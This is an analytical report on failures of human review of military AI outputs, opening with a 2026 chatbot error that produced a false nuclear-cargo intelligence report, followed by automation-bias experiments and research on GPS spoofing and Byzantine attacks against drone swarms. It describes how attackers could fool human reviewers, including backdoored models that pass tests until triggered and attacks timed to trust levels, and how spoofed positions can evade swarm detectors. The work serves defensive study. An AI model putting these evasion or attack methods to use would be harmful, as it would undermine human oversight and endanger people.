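The fullest public account of human review under wartime pressure concerns an error with no known attacker. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error in a September CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, there circulated across the US military an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

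According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the report began when a special operations analyst entered information from US Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

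Commanders are used to trusting documents in that format, and they treated this one as accurate. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

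CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between the two may be small, since a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relied on public reports, so it adds no independent confirmation, just as the news story in the fusion example added none to the villager's post.

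The chatbot made this mistake without enemy interference, but a planted falsehood could reach a commander the same way. An opponent could forge a cargo manifest or stage radio traffic about a shipment. The chatbot could combine the forgery with genuine intelligence, and the second use of AI could make the result look like an ordinary report. The commander would see a firm conclusion, with no sign that it depended on one doubtful document.

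The check that stopped the boarding might not have caught deliberate manipulation. Officials could reject the report once they found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. If an enemy had forged the manifest, the chatbot might have summarised it correctly, and the report would then have matched the manifest. To expose the forgery, officials would have needed a source that the forger had not tampered with, such as the port where the ship was loaded.

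The incident also doesn't show how often such checks succeed. The analyst and the first people to act on the report all missed the error, and the check that worked came very late. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Errors that nobody notices don't reach the press, so the known cases can't give a success rate.

The working conditions did not favour careful review. Officials told CNN that analysts were under pressure to produce intelligence faster because of AI, and that there was no single set of standards for verifying the tools' output. Several sources also said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, as Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* recounts.

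### Cadets, the public and a wrong answer from AI

An experiment with military cadets had more encouraging results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some of the features hidden. They gave an answer, received a suggestion, and could then keep or change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could be right or wrong. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth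 had no suggestion.

The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| AI was wrong and the participant switched to its answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| AI was right and the participant did not switch | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

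The first two percentages are shares of all rounds counted, including those with the opposite kind of advice. The last row is more useful for judging a safeguard because it covers only rounds where the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By this measure, wrong advice misled cadets about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six.

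Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as following wrong advice and algorithm aversion as failing to follow correct advice. By these definitions, aversion was far more common in both groups. But they warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answer.

The 516 rounds behind the 44 percent aversion figure also seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in all, close to the number counted. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as averse, so the figure is poor evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

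The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain, and the researchers do not claim to have identified it. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores. During practice, the public identified 52 percent of aircraft correctly, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 77 percent for the cadets, so the public had more reason to take advice. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which makes the effect of West Point's training hard to separate from that of three more years of public experience with AI.

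The participants' task was also easier in one important way than reviewing an AI-DSS's recommendations, because they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. An officer using Maven may start from a box that the software has already drawn. The experiment could measure only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. An attacker who hides a launcher from an AI-DSS relies on the reviewer making an error of omission.

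Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, and whether that source was an AI or a person made little difference. The well-tested source was wrong as often as the other in this experiment, although paying attention to testing is sensible in general. A model with a backdoor could get the same label by passing its tests.

### What changes under time pressure

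*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined AI advice in pathology and found that time pressure did not change how often people accepted wrong advice, an error called automation bias. The researchers had expected it to, and they suggest that the way they simulated the pressure might explain the result.

Time pressure increased the average weight of advice, which measures how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the AI's answer. If a doctor first estimates 30 percent, the AI suggests 70 and the doctor settles on 50, the weight is 0.5 because the doctor has moved half the distance. Mistakes caused by wrong advice also appeared to become more serious under time pressure, but time pressure seemed to harm performance less with AI help than without it. Hurried reviewers may therefore benefit more from AI help when the system is sound, but also make worse mistakes when it has been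 manipulated.

Whether reviewers correct an AI's mistakes depends on effort as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra work or when they already had a favourable view of AI. An intelligence analyst may be able to accept a recommendation with one click, but challenging it may mean finding another source and explaining the delay to a commander.

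### Why a good reviewer may stop objecting

Even a skilled reviewer faces a problem of numbers. Suppose an AI-DSS produces 1,000 recommendations and an opponent has manipulated 10 of them. A reviewer flags 80 percent of the manipulated ones and 10 percent of the good ones:

- 80 percent of the 10 manipulated recommendations gives 8 correct flags.
- 10 percent of the 990 good recommendations gives 99 false alarms.
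- Of the 107 flags in total, 8 are correct, or about 7 percent.

The review still does a lot of good, because only 2 of the 10 manipulated recommendations get through. But 99 of the reviewer's 107 flags are false alarms. Each false alarm delays a strike and may draw a complaint, while a manipulated recommendation that the reviewer approves may never be discovered, so almost all the feedback encourages the reviewer to flag less.

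If the reviewer gives in and flags only 5 percent of the good recommendations and 50 percent of the manipulated ones, false alarms fall to about 50, which everybody notices. But the share of flags that are correct barely rises, to about 9 percent, and 5 manipulated recommendations get through instead of 2.

If investigating each flag takes 20 minutes, 107 flags take about 36 hours of work. At the Army's hoped-for pace of a thousand decisions an hour, 36 people would have to check flags full-time, more than the whole Scarlet Dragon targeting team.

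### Attacks aimed at the reviewer

An attacker who wants reviewers to accept a false recommendation has good reason to attack rarely. After a few obvious errors, people hesitate to use a system, and an attacker cannot influence their decisions through a system they don't trust. Fan and colleagues call this a self-limiting loop. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks could have more influence than frequent ones. If the AI is right in the first several tasks, users check less carefully and can then miss a serious error.

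A backdoor suits this approach well, because the model stays accurate until the trigger appears. The error also needs to be plausible. Reviewers will question a recommendation to bomb an empty field, but they may not question one that places a real enemy unit in the wrong village. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Making an AI-DSS more accurate may therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors.

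An attack is harder to time in war than in a simulation. Fan and colleagues' simulated attack adapts to the user's trust, but a real opponent cannot see inside a classified operations room. The opponent might guess how much users trust the system from the pace of strikes, but that pace also depends on weather, ammunition and politics.

Reviewers are also more likely to accept a falsehood that fits what they already believe. The ship report appeared during a war that the US government justified partly by Iran's nuclear ambitions. A few months earlier, in November 2025, a US special operations team had boarded a ship off Sri Lanka and seized cargo bound from China to Iran, according to TRT World's *US forces intercept ship, seize cargo destined for Iran from China* (2025). The cargo was components with possible uses in conventional weapons, but the seizure may have made a Chinese ship with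 nuclear parts seem believable. No public account describes commanders reasoning this way.

An opponent could learn from the news what the other side expects to find, then plant evidence of it. The West Point experiment did little to measure this danger, because when the AI's wrong advice matched a participant's wrong first answer, the participant had nothing to change and the researchers did not count the case as automation bias.

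An opponent can use decoys and staged radio calls to lengthen the list of recommendations, which leaves reviewers less time for each decision. If 20 reviewers are working at the pace the Army hopes for, doubling the list cuts the time per decision from 72 seconds to 36. The reviewers can then examine each recommendation less carefully or leave some undecided, and either may help the opponent.

An attacker can also try to make reviewers distrust a sound system. Obvious errors help this attack because its goal is the loss of trust that limits other attacks. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, suppose the opponent makes more of the good ones look suspicious, so that the reviewer flags 20 percent of them instead of 10. The total number of flags rises to 206, of which only 4 percent are correct. Commanders may then ignore the reviewer or switch off the software, and either response gives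 the opponent something close to denial without jamming.

Rejecting correct information can be as deadly as accepting false information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Their fear led to the error without any attack on the system.

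### When human checks work

The case for human review is stronger than a list of failures suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks like those in their own work. Similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it.

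Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter. The survey's explanation that many participants had no incentive to check is an inference from comparing those studies. Still, the explanation fits the West Point result, since the cadets expect to use such systems in their careers. It also suggests that the worst laboratory figures exaggerate how easily an experienced targeting officer would accept a bad recommendation.

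Expertise helps most when reviewers have time to use it. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer decision times improved accuracy by letting people verify suggestions. Kahn and colleagues point to evidence that the best designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explaining each recommendation doesn't replace this checking, and explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

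An independent check can make flagged recommendations more reliable. In the earlier example, suppose a second reviewer examines the 107 flagged recommendations using a different source, such as a new satellite pass, and has the same success rates as the first. On average, this reviewer confirms 6.4 of the 8 correct flags and 9.9 of the 99 false alarms. About 39 percent of the confirmed flags are correct, compared with 7 percent of the original flags.

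If the force blocks only recommendations that both reviewers flag, an average of 3.6 manipulated ones get through instead of 2. The improvement largely disappears if both reviewers read the same screen.

Reviewers may not control how much checking they can do. According to early reports, Israeli officers using Lavender had only seconds to judge each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. If a commander sets that level too low, a reviewer can follow every instruction and still approve a false target.

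As a compromise, reviewers could reserve the slow check for decisions with the gravest consequences. Boarding a ship that belongs to a nuclear-armed power clearly qualifies, and in that case the closer look came just in time. A strike on one more truck or warehouse probably wouldn't get the slow check, so an opponent who understood the rule could plant many small falsehoods instead of one large one.

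## How can deceiving one drone disrupt the rest of a swarm?

Drones in a swarm act without waiting for human review, and they steer partly by the positions their neighbours report. A drone deceived about its own position can therefore send others off course, even if their sensors work perfectly.

The most commonly studied attacks start with satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals from satellites, such as GPS satellites. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them, so a receiver may accept a stronger counterfeit and calculate a position the attacker has chosen. Jamming can also be destructive. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) cites a drone show in Hong Kong where GPS jamming brought down 46 drones.

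### How a drone adds up its goals

A typical swarm controller gives every drone three goals: reach the destination, avoid collisions and stay with the group. The software turns each goal into a velocity, meaning a speed in a particular direction, and adds them up:

velocity = goal term + avoidance term + cohesion term

The avoidance term points away from obstacles and from drones that are too close, while the cohesion term points towards neighbours that are too far away. These terms often conflict, and designers set the weight of each in advance.

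Suppose a drone is passing an obstacle while its neighbour flies on the far side. Avoidance pushes the drone away from the obstacle at 1.0 metre per second. Cohesion pulls it the other way, towards the neighbour, at 0.1 metres per second for every metre of excess spacing. The table leaves out the goal term, which points straight ahead.

| Excess spacing the drone calculates | Cohesion | Net sideways motion |
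|---|---|---|
| 4 m (the true figure) | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s away from the obstacle |
| 9 m (neighbour's report is 5 m wrong) | 0.9 m/s | 0.1 m/s away from the obstacle |
| 14 m (neighbour's report is 10 m wrong) | 1.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s towards the obstacle |

The direction reverses once the error exceeds 6 metres. Many detectors would miss an error of that size because they ignore deviations under about 10 metres to avoid false alarms from ordinary GPS inaccuracy. That tolerance is usually safe for a lone drone, but not when neighbouring drones use its reports to steer.

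The effect also depends on when the false report starts and how long it lasts. A drone moving at 0.4 metres per second takes 10 seconds to reach an obstacle 4 metres away. If the false report stops after 5 seconds, the drone is still 2 metres from the obstacle and starts moving away again. If the report starts early and lasts too long, the drone may cross in front of the obstacle and pass it safely on the other side.

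The attacker deceives one drone and a different one crashes, so investigators who recovered the wreck would find a working receiver. Comparing the messages the deceived drone sent its neighbours would not help either, because every message gives the same wrong position.

The example keeps the avoidance push constant. Many real controllers increase it as the obstacle gets closer, and the drone would escape if the push could grow beyond 1.4 metres per second. The tuning determines whether the push can grow that large, so researchers have tested published controllers to find out.

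### What the SwarmFuzz success rates measure

Yao and colleagues used fuzzing, a form of automated testing that tries many inputs until something fails. They simulated two controllers. The Vicsek algorithm, which other researchers have flown on 30 real drones, prioritises formation, and its swarm had to travel about 230 metres past one obstacle. The Olfati-Saber algorithm prioritises avoidance, and its swarm explored a 300-metre square with 14 obstacles.

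Each swarm had 5, 10 or 15 drones. The researchers shifted one member's GPS position sideways by 5 or 10 metres and ran 100 missions for every combination. No drone crashed in missions without an attack.

Their first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, estimates which drone has the most influence over the others. It found weaknesses in 48.8 percent of Vicsek missions, a result first reported in *SwarmFuzz* (2023), but none in Olfati-Saber missions. A later tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, compares how a drone passes an obstacle with and without a neighbour's false position. It found weaknesses in 60.2 percent of Vicsek missions and 86.5 percent of Olfati-Saber missions. SwarmFuzzGraph had missed the Olfati-Saber weaknesses because its search was poor, so a developer who used only that tool would have wrongly judged Olfati-Saber the safer system.

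| Missions in which SwarmFuzzBinary found a weakness | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 m error | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 m error | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m error | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms did worse, but they were also more crowded because the drones always started within the same 50-metre range. The experiment cannot separate the effects of swarm size and density, and Yao and colleagues attribute the trend to density. A large swarm that spread out might do much better.

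These percentages are the share of missions in which the tool finds at least one combination of drone, direction and timing that makes another drone crash or stop making progress. They don't measure the chance that a real attack would work, because the tool can replay the same mission many times, while an attacker in the field gets one attempt. For five Vicsek drones and a 10-metre error, SwarmFuzzGraph found a weakness in 49 percent of missions. Random choices found one in only 8 percent of missions, even with about 20 replays.

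Yao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the control algorithm, the swarm's route and the obstacle's coordinates, and could deceive one drone without affecting its neighbours. They altered the GPS readings in software, without a transmitter, and left out wind and other natural disturbances. Both controllers relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions.

In the Vicsek swarm, the pull of the formation overpowered avoidance, as in the worked example, and a drone hit the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber swarm gave avoidance a higher priority, but its drones collided with one another instead. Sometimes a drone surrounded by neighbours stopped in front of an obstacle and was hit by another drone. The false position needed to last only about 1 second on average in the Olfati-Saber swarm, compared with 8 seconds in the Vicsek swarm, so a slow detector would often raise the alarm too late.

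### Raven and the phantom neighbour

One drone can mislead another even when they aren't flying in formation. Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, tested collision-avoidance software for drones that each have their own destination. Every drone broadcasts its position and speed, and the others steer around its reported position, so a false position makes them avoid a drone that isn't there.

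Their tool, Raven, searches for false data injections, meaning false values in the readings or messages on which a control system acts. It looks for injections that produce one of five results:

- a drone collides with another drone;
- a drone collides with an obstacle;
- a drone fails to arrive within twice its normal time;
- a drone gets stuck for at least 5 seconds, which the researchers call deadlock;
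- a drone enters an area that the attacker chose and that it would not otherwise have visited, which they call herding.

The team tried each goal ten times on each of two algorithms, ORCA and GLAS, with five false injections per attack. ORCA calculates a safe velocity from the positions and speeds of nearby drones, while GLAS learned its behaviour from examples. Raven succeeded in 99 of the 100 runs, failing only in one herding attempt on GLAS.

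A single false position could be enough to achieve any of the attacker's goals against ORCA. Against GLAS, one was enough to cause a collision, but the other goals required three. Yeke and colleagues attribute ORCA's weakness to the way it can sharply change a drone's velocity at every step. GLAS changes course more smoothly.

Like the SwarmFuzz figures, these rates depend on a careful search. Five random false positions caused a collision in 10 percent of attempts and never produced a delay, a deadlock or herding. In one test, a deadlock attack that had succeeded still worked when the false position came one or two seconds earlier, but failed when it came one or two seconds later, because the drones had already passed the obstacle. The attacker also had to know the algorithm and every drone's starting point and destination.

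Ordinary detectors, which compare each satellite reading with the position the drone's software predicted, gave little protection. Neither of the two detectors tested raised an alarm at its normal setting. At a more sensitive setting, the better one caught 89 percent of the false readings, but only 39 percent of its alarms were correct.

Yeke and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulators, one of which used the same autopilot software as many real drones. They also flew three very small drones in a room 6 metres square, where a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions. The researchers inserted false position data from inside the system, and one drone took the longer way around an obstacle. The flight shows that real drones respond to false positions as the simulation predicted, but not that an outsider could deliver those positions by radio.

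Yeke and colleagues assume that the drones have no cameras for checking a neighbour's report. They justify this with 32,190 flight logs from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, of which only 0.8 percent came from drones with vision sensors. But those logs are public and are weak evidence about military drones, many of which need a camera to find their targets.

The results also don't carry over easily from one system to another. SwarmFuzz found no collisions when the team ran it against ORCA and GLAS, partly because it tests only constant sideways errors. Each success rate is specific to one search method, algorithm and map, so a ministry cannot apply these figures to its own swarm.

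### An outside drone that sends no false signals

An attacker can also exploit the avoidance rules by flying another drone near the swarm. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) describes a testing tool that does this in simulation. The outside drone never touches the others, but their attempts to avoid it can lead them into walls or one another. Encryption and authenticated navigation do not prevent this, because the outside drone sends no false data.

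The researchers found 46 published algorithms with source code, but only 26 of them ran and only four suited the test. Those four contained 42 flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed. One flaw made a drone far from the group fly straight at a wall, because the pull back to the group had become stronger than the push away from the wall. The worked example describes the same flaw, but there a false report triggers it instead of a real separation.

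Jung and colleagues fixed it by capping every force, with a much higher cap on the force that pushes drones away from obstacles. In the worked example, limiting cohesion to 0.8 metres per second would leave the drone moving away from the obstacle at 0.2 metres per second, whatever its neighbour reported. But the caps often left the swarm stuck, so they had to add a rule that makes the leader wait for drones that fall far behind. Two other fixes for the same algorithm conflicted until the researchers adjusted the settings by hand.

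Other flaws were simple programming mistakes. One algorithm could assign a search task to a drone that had already crashed, then wait forever for the result. An enemy could exploit this without any deception, by shooting down one drone.

A later tool finds failures more often. In *RSFuzz* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,000 missions by four drones running Adaptive Swarm, one of the algorithms Jung and colleagues had tested. A single attack drone caused 1,803 missions to fail using RSFuzz's method, 1,521 using SwarmFlawFinder's, and 278 when placed at random near a random member. Without an attack drone, about 2 percent of missions failed.

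This attack drone had a large advantage because the tool simulated the swarm's next move before choosing each new position for the drone. Zhou and colleagues report even higher failure rates with several attack drones, but those drones can jump instantly to a new place, which no real aircraft can do. The team also reproduced some of the failures with small real drones.

In war, the outside drone would have to find the swarm, keep up with it and survive. Defenders could also see it, unlike a false signal. But its operator could watch the swarm's reactions and adjust.

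### When the swarm divides up an area

Swarms that search or guard an area often use a different rule. Each drone is responsible for the ground closer to it than to any other drone, and flies to the centre of that ground. This movement changes the boundaries, so the drones repeat the calculation until their areas are nearly equal.

Suppose two drones, A and B, watch a 10-kilometre road, and each can see 2.5 kilometres in either direction. They settle at the 2.5- and 7.5-kilometre marks and cover the whole road between them. An attacker then makes B's receiver show a position 2 kilometres farther along than the true one. B appears to be at 9.5, so both drones recalculate and move. They settle when their reported positions are back at 2.5 and 7.5, but B is really at 5.5. It can see only as far as the 8-kilometre mark, so the last 2 kilometres are unwatched, while the operator's map shows full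 coverage.

In *Analyzing the Impact of GNSS Spoofing on the Formation of Unmanned Vehicles* (2023), Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas simulated shorter attacks on swarms that follow this rule. They gave one drone a false position for one, two or three rounds of the calculation, using ten sets of starting positions and 75 runs for each combination of set and method. In the worst cases, the swarm took more than three times as many rounds as normal to settle, and its drones flew almost five times as far. Flying that much farther could drain a small drone's battery before it started covering its area.

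Those are extreme cases. When the false position was only slightly wrong, the drones flew at most twice the normal distance. In some cases the swarm settled faster than it would have without an attack, though not always in a useful arrangement. Some attacks also changed the area each drone ended up covering. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use this to create a blind spot, but their simulations don't show that an attacker could reliably choose which area goes unwatched.

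### Can a false signal reach only one drone?

Most of these satellite-navigation attacks need a false signal that reaches one drone and misses its neighbours, and researchers disagree about whether this is possible. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a weak false signal did not affect receivers two metres away. Yeke and colleagues cite theory and an experiment in which directional antennas singled out one receiver among several. Ranganathan and colleagues warn that practical difficulties may make attacking a single drone in a swarm infeasible with current technology.

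In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo (2026) consider a version of the attack that deceives each drone separately. They infer from earlier work that each transmitter would have to stay within tens of metres of its target. The sceptics' case is stronger for a military swarm in flight, because the attacker would have to follow a moving drone closely. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Yeke and colleagues sent a false navigation signal to a flying swarm.

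An ordinary spoofing transmitter reaches all the drones at once, so they all calculate nearly the same position. A swarm 90 metres wide suddenly appears to shrink to a point, which software can easily recognise as impossible. Recognising the attack does not restore the true positions, though, so the swarm may still have to stop or turn back. The effect is close to jamming, but the attacker can no longer steer individual drones.

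### Checking positions against measured distances

Drones can detect a single false position by using radio to measure the distances between them and comparing those with the reported positions. Suppose two drones are 20 metres apart and one reports a position that is wrong by 10 metres. If the error is directly away from the other drone, the reported distance is 30 metres, and the 10-metre difference is obvious. If the error is sideways, the reported distance is √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 metres, and ordinary GPS error could hide the 2.4-metre difference. The check therefore works best with several neighbours in different directions.

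This defence fails if the attacker shifts every drone by the same amount. Let z₁ and z₂ be two reported positions and c the shift:

(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂

If spoofing shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount, the distances between those positions stay the same. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, rebuilt a published detector that relies on these distances and tested it against a slow common shift. It raised an alarm only 1.7 percent of the time, less than its normal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A common shift would not make the drones collide with one another, but it could take the whole swarm to the wrong place with its formation intact.

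Inertial sensors, which measure a drone's acceleration and rotation, can help detect the shift. In simulated flights, a monitor that compared GPS readings with the position predicted by the drone's navigation software detected the shift in all 20 runs at every speed tested. It also gave one false alarm in ten flights without an attack. The monitor can warn of a problem but cannot calculate the swarm's true position.

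To recover the true positions, some drones need a reference that does not depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a radio beacon at a known place. The others can then work out their positions from the measured distances. In Park and Yoo's simulations, this method reduced a false shift of about 10 metres to a typical error of 0.39 metres for drones without their own reference.

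The reference can drift as well, and an attacker may hide behind that drift. If its error grows at a rate γ, the attack starts at time tₛ and the flight lasts for time T, the slowest shift that their simplest detector can reliably notice is

v = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

If a reference drifts by 3 centimetres per second on a 10-minute flight and an attack begins after 2.5 minutes, the limit is 2 × 3 / 0.75, or 8 centimetres per second. Over the remaining 450 seconds, a slightly slower shift could move the swarm almost 36 metres without an alarm, and measurement noise would allow somewhat more. Using a fixed beacon that does not drift prevents most of this undetected movement. Detectors that look for when the drift changes can also reduce it.

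In their transmitter study, Park and Yoo found a way to detect shifts common to the whole swarm without extra sensors. To move the whole swarm together, an attacker needs several coordinated transmitters, which are usually a few kilometres away, while real satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. A signal from a nearby transmitter has a noticeably curved wavefront, so it reaches drones at the edge of the swarm slightly late. For a drone at distance q from the centre of the swarm and a transmitter at distance d, the extra path is about q²/(2d), or 20 centimetres when q is 45 metres and d is 5 kilometres. The attacker can delay the whole signal, but this delays it equally for every drone and cannot remove the differences caused by the curve.

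In simulations with 16 drones, the test detected this kind of attack in 13 to 60 percent of 10-second periods in straight flight. If the periods were independent, the chance of an alarm within a minute would be 57 percent at the low end and over 99 percent at the high end. With precise receivers, the test caught the attack in every period when the formation turned. A wider swarm is harder to deceive, because doubling its width forces the attacker to move the transmitters four times as far away to escape detection. The test has not been tried on real drones or real signals.

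### From simulation to the front

Some drones in Ukraine, including the cargo drones described earlier, already fly without satellite navigation, and Russia's V2U resists electronic warfare. These designs are indirect evidence that interference is a serious problem there, but they do not show whether the cause is jamming or spoofing. None of the simulation studies describes a wartime case in which one deceived drone made its neighbours crash.

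Military swarms can also have better protection than the simulated ones. Encrypted military navigation signals are much harder to forge, although an enemy can still jam them or rebroadcast genuine ones. Cheap drones may lack receivers for these signals. *Breaking the Formation* (Ranganathan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that swarm drones have no advanced protection against spoofing because it would cost too much. That is plausible for drones an army expects to lose, but less so for a small group of expensive ones.

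A camera can show that the obstacle is closer than the controller has calculated, or that a neighbour is not where it reports. It works less well in darkness or smoke, and physical patterns can cause the recognition software to make errors. An inertial sensor can help reject a sudden 10-metre jump in the satellite position, but it loses accuracy over time. Each sensor helps most if the controller uses it to check the satellite position. Even an excellent camera does not protect a drone from a neighbour's false report if its images go only to the operator.

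The attacker's need for information may be an even greater obstacle. Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn the route from data produced in pre-flight simulations, but an army would normally keep such data secret. A captured drone might reveal the control algorithm, but not where the next swarm will fly or which obstacles it will pass. Many of the attacks must be accurate to within a few metres and a few seconds. An attacker without that information can still cause disorder, but the random trials suggest it would usually fail to cause a particular crash.

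Some defences need no new equipment. Designers can limit the cohesion term and smooth out sudden changes in reported positions, although the swarm then regroups more slowly after a real separation and reacts later when a neighbour really swerves. Drones that already measure the distances between them can use those measurements instead of the reported positions to keep formation. In the worked example, the drone would then calculate 4 metres of excess spacing rather than 14 and keep moving away from the obstacle.

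## What happens when a member sends false messages or the links are jammed?

A drone with a spoofed satellite position gives its neighbours the wrong position even though its software works as designed. A captured drone can do more damage, because whoever controls it can choose every message it sends. Engineers call a drone a Byzantine member if it may send any false message, including different messages to different members. The term also covers faulty drones, since the rest of the group often can't tell whether a false message comes from a broken sensor or an attacker.

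### Dead robots and misleading ones

Swarms cope fairly well with members that simply stop working. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. They disabled one or two robots and measured how long the others took to leave them behind.

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
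|---|---|
| Comparison: a failure that does not slow the group | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds, in 6 of 10 runs |

No robot in the experiment deliberately sent false signals. A dead robot was only an obstacle, but one whose motors had failed held the others back because it kept flashing the infrared signal they steer towards. With two such robots, the group broke down in the other four runs. Times varied a lot from run to run, and the small gap between no slowing and one dead robot may be chance, but the effect of motor failure was much larger.

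Adding robots does not necessarily make a swarm more reliable, because a larger group has more members that can fail and takes longer to get clear of each one that does. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that a swarm of 40 would be only 50 percent reliable if each robot failed once every eight hours on average.

### One stubborn value

Where programmers write a swarm's rules by hand, rather than have the swarm learn them, members often reach consensus by repeated averaging. Suppose four honest drones hold the values 10, 10, 11 and 9 for some shared quantity, and a captured fifth drone reports 100. Each honest drone averages all five:

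(10 + 10 + 11 + 9 + 100) / 5 = 28

If the captured drone keeps reporting 100, the honest drones move to 42.4 in the second round and pass 90 by the tenth. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) points out that a member that never changes its value can eventually bring the whole group to that value. A simple limit could reject an impossible speed but not a false heading, since a drone can fly in any direction.

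LeBlanc and colleagues studied a filter that works without identifying which drones are sending false values. The designer sets F, the maximum number of such drones the group should withstand. In each round, a drone discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. For example, if F is 1 and a drone holding 10 receives 10, 11, 9 and 100, it discards 100 and 9 and averages 10, 10 and 11 to get about 10.3.

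The filter discarded one true value, 9, because the drone could not tell which extreme was false. But the honest drones' values always stay within their starting range, here 9 to 11, as long as no more than F drones send false values. This protects the honest drones well when their starting values are close together. If their initial headings range from 40 to 120 degrees, a drone sending false values can still change the group's heading substantially within that range.

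### How many liars a group can outvote

Some decisions, such as whether to attack or hold back, have no middle value. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how large a group must be to agree on such a decision when some members may lie.

Suppose drone A gives orders to drones B and C, and one of the three may be lying. B receives "attack" from A, but C tells B that A's order was "retreat". B cannot tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying, because it sees the same messages in both cases. Since A may be honest, B must attack. But if A is the liar, C is in the same position and must obey its own order to retreat, so the two honest drones do opposite things. A fourth drone solves the problem, because the three receivers can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

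In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f liars when messages are unsigned. The original method also takes a great many messages:

| Drones | Liars the group can withstand | Messages needed to agree on one order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | no method works with one liar |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 156 |
| 10 | 3 | 3,609 |

Later protocols need far fewer messages, but when messages are unsigned, the limit on how many members sending false messages a group can withstand remains. Swarmer's first combat group, with one scout and two bombers, is too small for such a protocol to withstand even one, though its operator could settle a disagreement. The groups of 25 that the company has tested could in principle withstand eight.

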